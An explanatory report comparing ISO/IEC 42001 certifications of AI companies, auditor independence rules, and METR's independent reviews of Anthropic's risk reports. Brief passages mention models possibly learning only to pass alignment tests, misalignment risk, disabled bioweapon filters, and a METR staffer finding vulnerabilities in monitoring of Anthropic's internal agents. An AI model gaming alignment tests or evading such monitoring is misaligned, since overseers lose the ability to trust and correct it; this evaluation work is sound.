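Microsoft used Mastermind, a certification body accredited by the International Accreditation Service. Mastermind first certified Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, as Bell (2025) reported in March in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. Microsoft announced in July 2025 that Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot had followed. Copilot's 2026 audit produced no nonconformities and no observations for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot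 trust test*. Neither Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, nor Google Cloud's page on the standard names Google Cloud's certifier. The page lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as covered and refers readers to IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates. Coalfire had earlier assessed Google Cloud's readiness for the standard, as Manfra and Godfrey describe in *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, but it is unlikely to be the certifier because it announced its own ANAB accreditation only in June 2025, six months after Google's certificate, according to Young (2025) in *Coalfire Earns ANAB Accreditation for ISO 42001, Advancing Global AI Governance Standards*.

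### How the scopes compare

AWS, Oracle, IBM and Workday all tie their certified management systems to particular products or models, and none describes its certificate as covering all its AI work. Workday comes closest to full coverage, with most of its products in scope. AWS began with four of its many services, Oracle divided its business into five systems, and IBM chose one model family.

The scopes also cover different kinds of work. IBM's covers making models, AWS's includes a service that gives customers access to other companies' models, and Workday's covers finished software in which AI is one of many components. A nonconformity at IBM might involve training data, while one at Workday might involve how the company tells customers what an AI feature does.

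ServiceNow, whichever firm certified it, published a more complete scope than any of the four. In a footnote, Elmer states that the management system supports ServiceNow AI, including agents and tools that use both the company's own models and those of other developers. He lists the company's roles as producer and provider, and cites version 1.0 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 22 August 2025. These details let a customer ask for the right document and notice when it changes.

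The differences matter most when one company's model runs on another company's service. When IBM released Granite 4.0, Crouse reported that the company expected to offer the models soon through Amazon SageMaker JumpStart and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. An Azure customer could cite Schellman's certificate for how IBM develops Granite and, if Microsoft's scope includes models from outside suppliers, Mastermind's certificate for how Microsoft manages its model service. An Amazon customer could also cite IBM's certificate, but SageMaker was not among the four services that AWS announced as certified in 2024.

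## How much does such a certificate say about whether an AI system is safe?

A valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that an outside auditor examined how a company manages the AI work within the certificate's scope. It is weak evidence about how any AI system behaves, because the standard sets no pass mark for accuracy, bias or resistance to misuse. Manimbo (2026), who leads Schellman's AI and ISO services, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs".

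The rules for certification bodies also distinguish between an organisation's management system and its products. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006, requires these firms to carry insurance or something equivalent. According to a note, this covers damage from a client's failure to meet its organisational obligations under the standard, not product liability. Certifying an AI product requires a separate scheme under another standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme can take the management certificate into account to avoid repeating work.

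### What the client decides

Much of what the auditors test depends on decisions the client has already made. Manimbo writes that organisations can scope their certification "as they see fit". That slightly overstates their freedom, since they can't leave out significant processes and risks, but they can still leave out whole products. AWS initially included only four services.

The client also sets the level of risk it will accept. Suppose two shops each run a chatbot that sometimes invents refund rules. The first shop accepts this in 1% of conversations and the second in 5%. Both chatbots do it in 3%, and neither shop responds. The auditors could record a nonconformity against only the first shop, because it exceeded its own limit. They could object to the second shop's limit if it had never considered the effect on customers, but not just because they would have set a lower one. Since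 the shop with the stricter limit can get the worse audit, counting nonconformities is a poor way to compare companies.

If a company gives acceptable reasons for excluding a control, the auditors do not test it, although Manimbo and Sigman expect nearly all the controls to apply to any organisation to some degree.

### The case for certification

Defenders of certification argue that AI often does harm because of how people organise the work around it. Manimbo lists unclear accountability, insufficient oversight, gaps in data governance and a lack of monitoring. An auditor can look for all of these problems, most of which a test of the model alone would miss. Once a company has named an owner for each risk and recorded why it accepted that risk, its managers will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew. Auditors also come back every year, so staff cannot write the documents once and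 then ignore them.

An incident at Anthropic supports this argument, but it is also a reason not to rely on the certificate. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The figures come from Anthropic's Risk Report.

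An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could reasonably ask whether somebody decided to leave the filters off, who approved that, and who was supposed to notice. These are questions about management, and making the model behave better would not have answered them. Anthropic already held its certificate when the gap began, and its first surveillance audit was due during those months. The incident shows that a certified company can go eleven months without running an important safeguard on part of its traffic. It does not show that Schellman missed anything, because it is unknown whether the platforms were within the certificate's scope or the auditors' sample.

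Accounts from satisfied companies cannot establish whether certification improves a company's practice. StackAware's rehearsal for its audit exposed policies that outsiders could barely read, a real but modest benefit. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that standards "gave us structure" for managing AI risks. But companies that seek certification may have been better managed to begin with. A convincing study would follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones from before the first audit and compare outcomes that do not count toward certification, such as how often serious incidents happen and how quickly the companies correct them.

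### A hospital that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock

Suppose a hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock to draft discharge summaries, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened during a stay and which medicines to take afterwards. One summary leaves out a blood thinner. The hospital bought the service partly because Anthropic and AWS both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from Schellman.

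Anthropic's certificate covers how Anthropic manages its AI work. The auditors may have checked that Anthropic considered medical uses in an impact assessment, kept records of its tests, and gets error reports to people who can act on them. The hospital should read the certificate to see whether it includes Claude on another company's cloud.

AWS's certificate, which included Bedrock in 2024, is about how AWS manages that service. The auditors may have looked at how AWS deals with the developers whose models it offers and what it tells customers about their responsibilities. They had no particular reason to check Claude's summaries against medical records.

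Neither certificate covers what the hospital does. The hospital chose the task, wrote the instructions, and decided whether a doctor would check each draft and which parts of the patient's record Claude would be given. The blood thinner may be missing because the medication list was not included. AWS tells customers in its FAQ that they are "not automatically certified by association", but adds that its certificate may make it easier for them to get their own.

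If the hospital did that, auditors would check whether it had assessed the risks, put somebody in charge of them and followed its own procedures. Even with all three certificates in place, it could be that nobody had measured how often the summaries leave out a medicine. The hospital could have clinicians compare a few hundred drafts with the full records before it starts using the summaries. It should repeat the comparison whenever it moves to a new version of Claude, because the error rate can change without affecting any of the certificates.

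### Can an auditor be independent of a client who pays?

Schellman's clients pay for their own audits. There are many certification bodies, and one that refuses too many certificates may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, the certification body must manage this risk. The text reproduced by NABCB lists finances and contracts among the sources of threats to impartiality. The certification body must evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. It must also consult interested parties, who can include regulators, consumer organisations and its clients' customers, and no single interest may dominate. If its relationship with a client poses an unacceptable threat to impartiality, it must not certify that client.

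Under the same rules, a certification body may not sell management system consultancy to the clients it certifies or carry out their internal audits. If it has already done an internal audit for a company, the recognised remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying the company's system. A person who has advised a client is also recognised as needing a two-year gap before taking part in its audit.

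ISO/IEC 42006 added more specific rules for AI in July 2025, more than seven months after AWS announced its certificate and almost six months after Anthropic did. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or recommend specific solutions for their AI systems. ISO also bars it from conducting internal audits for them, even if it calls the audits assessments or inspections, and from outsourcing the certification work.

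The firm may still teach public courses if it gives only generic information. It may also examine a client before the audit, but only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.

The ban on consultancy therefore predates 2025 and already applied when Schellman audited AWS and Anthropic. The more detailed AI rules in ISO/IEC 42006 came later. ANAB now lists that standard among its requirements, so later audits of both companies should follow it.

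Schellman states in its published policy that the firm and its staff are "always independent in fact and appearance" from clients. It has appointed an independent impartiality committee, and staff outside the project team consider appeals. It does not publish complaints unless a court requires it, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has challenged one of its AI certificates. A version of the policy from around the summer of 2025 lists ANAB accreditations for five standards but mentions neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006. ANAB had accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, so the page was probably out of date.

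Schellman's help with StackAware's risk register shows how hard it can be to tell explanation from advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows an auditor to clarify requirements, so explaining what the register had to contain would be fine. Recommending a particular way to organise it would be closer to consultancy. It is unclear from Schellman's account which of these happened. The audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, and ANAB observed it.

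### How METR's reviews differ from a certification audit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, asks a different question about Anthropic, which is whether the evidence supports the company's claims about risk. In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that the expected harm from known misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, is low. Claims like these can be false even if the company followed all its procedures.

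In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Schellman could agree with all of this and still find that Anthropic's risk assessment process meets the standard.

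For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the staff-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the newer arrangement, which the company compares to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions within narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

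METR published two further reports on 5 November, after what it calls a high-access assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from them, not just the narrow categories it had announced.

| | Schellman's certification audit | METR's October review | METR's November reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the management system meet the standard? | Does Anthropic's evidence show that the risk from misaligned models is low? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research, and how dangerous is that? |
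| Evidence | Interviews and a sample of documents and records | The internal Risk Report | The internal Risk Report and extensive other private data |
| Limits on publication | The audit report is confidential | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Public result | A certificate | A written review | Two written reports |

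METR's greatest advantage for an outside reader is that it can publish unfavourable conclusions, which a certificate cannot include. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which was weak evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and broad questions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of the November reports, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

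METR also tests some safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A certification auditor would normally check that the company monitors its agents and deals with the results, but would not have to break into the system.

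Giving an assessor more access does not always let the public see more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the other November report, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see, much as they trust Schellman's.

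METR's independence is also open to question. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. The paper also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but these conditions do not cover friendships. Schellman has a more obvious financial conflict because its clients pay it, but it also works under detailed impartiality rules that an accreditation body checks.

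More fundamentally, METR has no agreed standard to audit against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. ISO/IEC 42001 audits are more repeatable because auditors check every client against the same clauses, but much of that consistency comes from leaving the hardest questions to the client.

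The hospital would also learn little about its discharge summaries from METR's reviews, which cover catastrophic risks rather than errors such as a missing blood thinner.

### Does the certificate count under the EU AI Act?

A certificate can gain legal weight if a law recognises the standard behind it. In February 2026, Manimbo and Sigman wrote that Colorado's AI Act recognises adherence to ISO/IEC 42001 as a potential safe harbour, meaning some protection from liability. The current text of the law may differ.

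The European Union's AI Act relies on European standards written to match its requirements. Once the European Commission has formally recognised such a standard, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard designed for the Act in July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. When she wrote, the Commission still had to recognise the standard before companies could benefit from the presumption. She adds that the two standards overlap but are not interchangeable, because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with AI management in general and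 the European standard with specific legal duties.

Bologa expects companies to adopt both, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Companies have some time, since the EU has postponed some of the most demanding obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. A company that holds only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have to show that it meets each legal requirement, just like a company without one, though it will probably have more of the paperwork ready.
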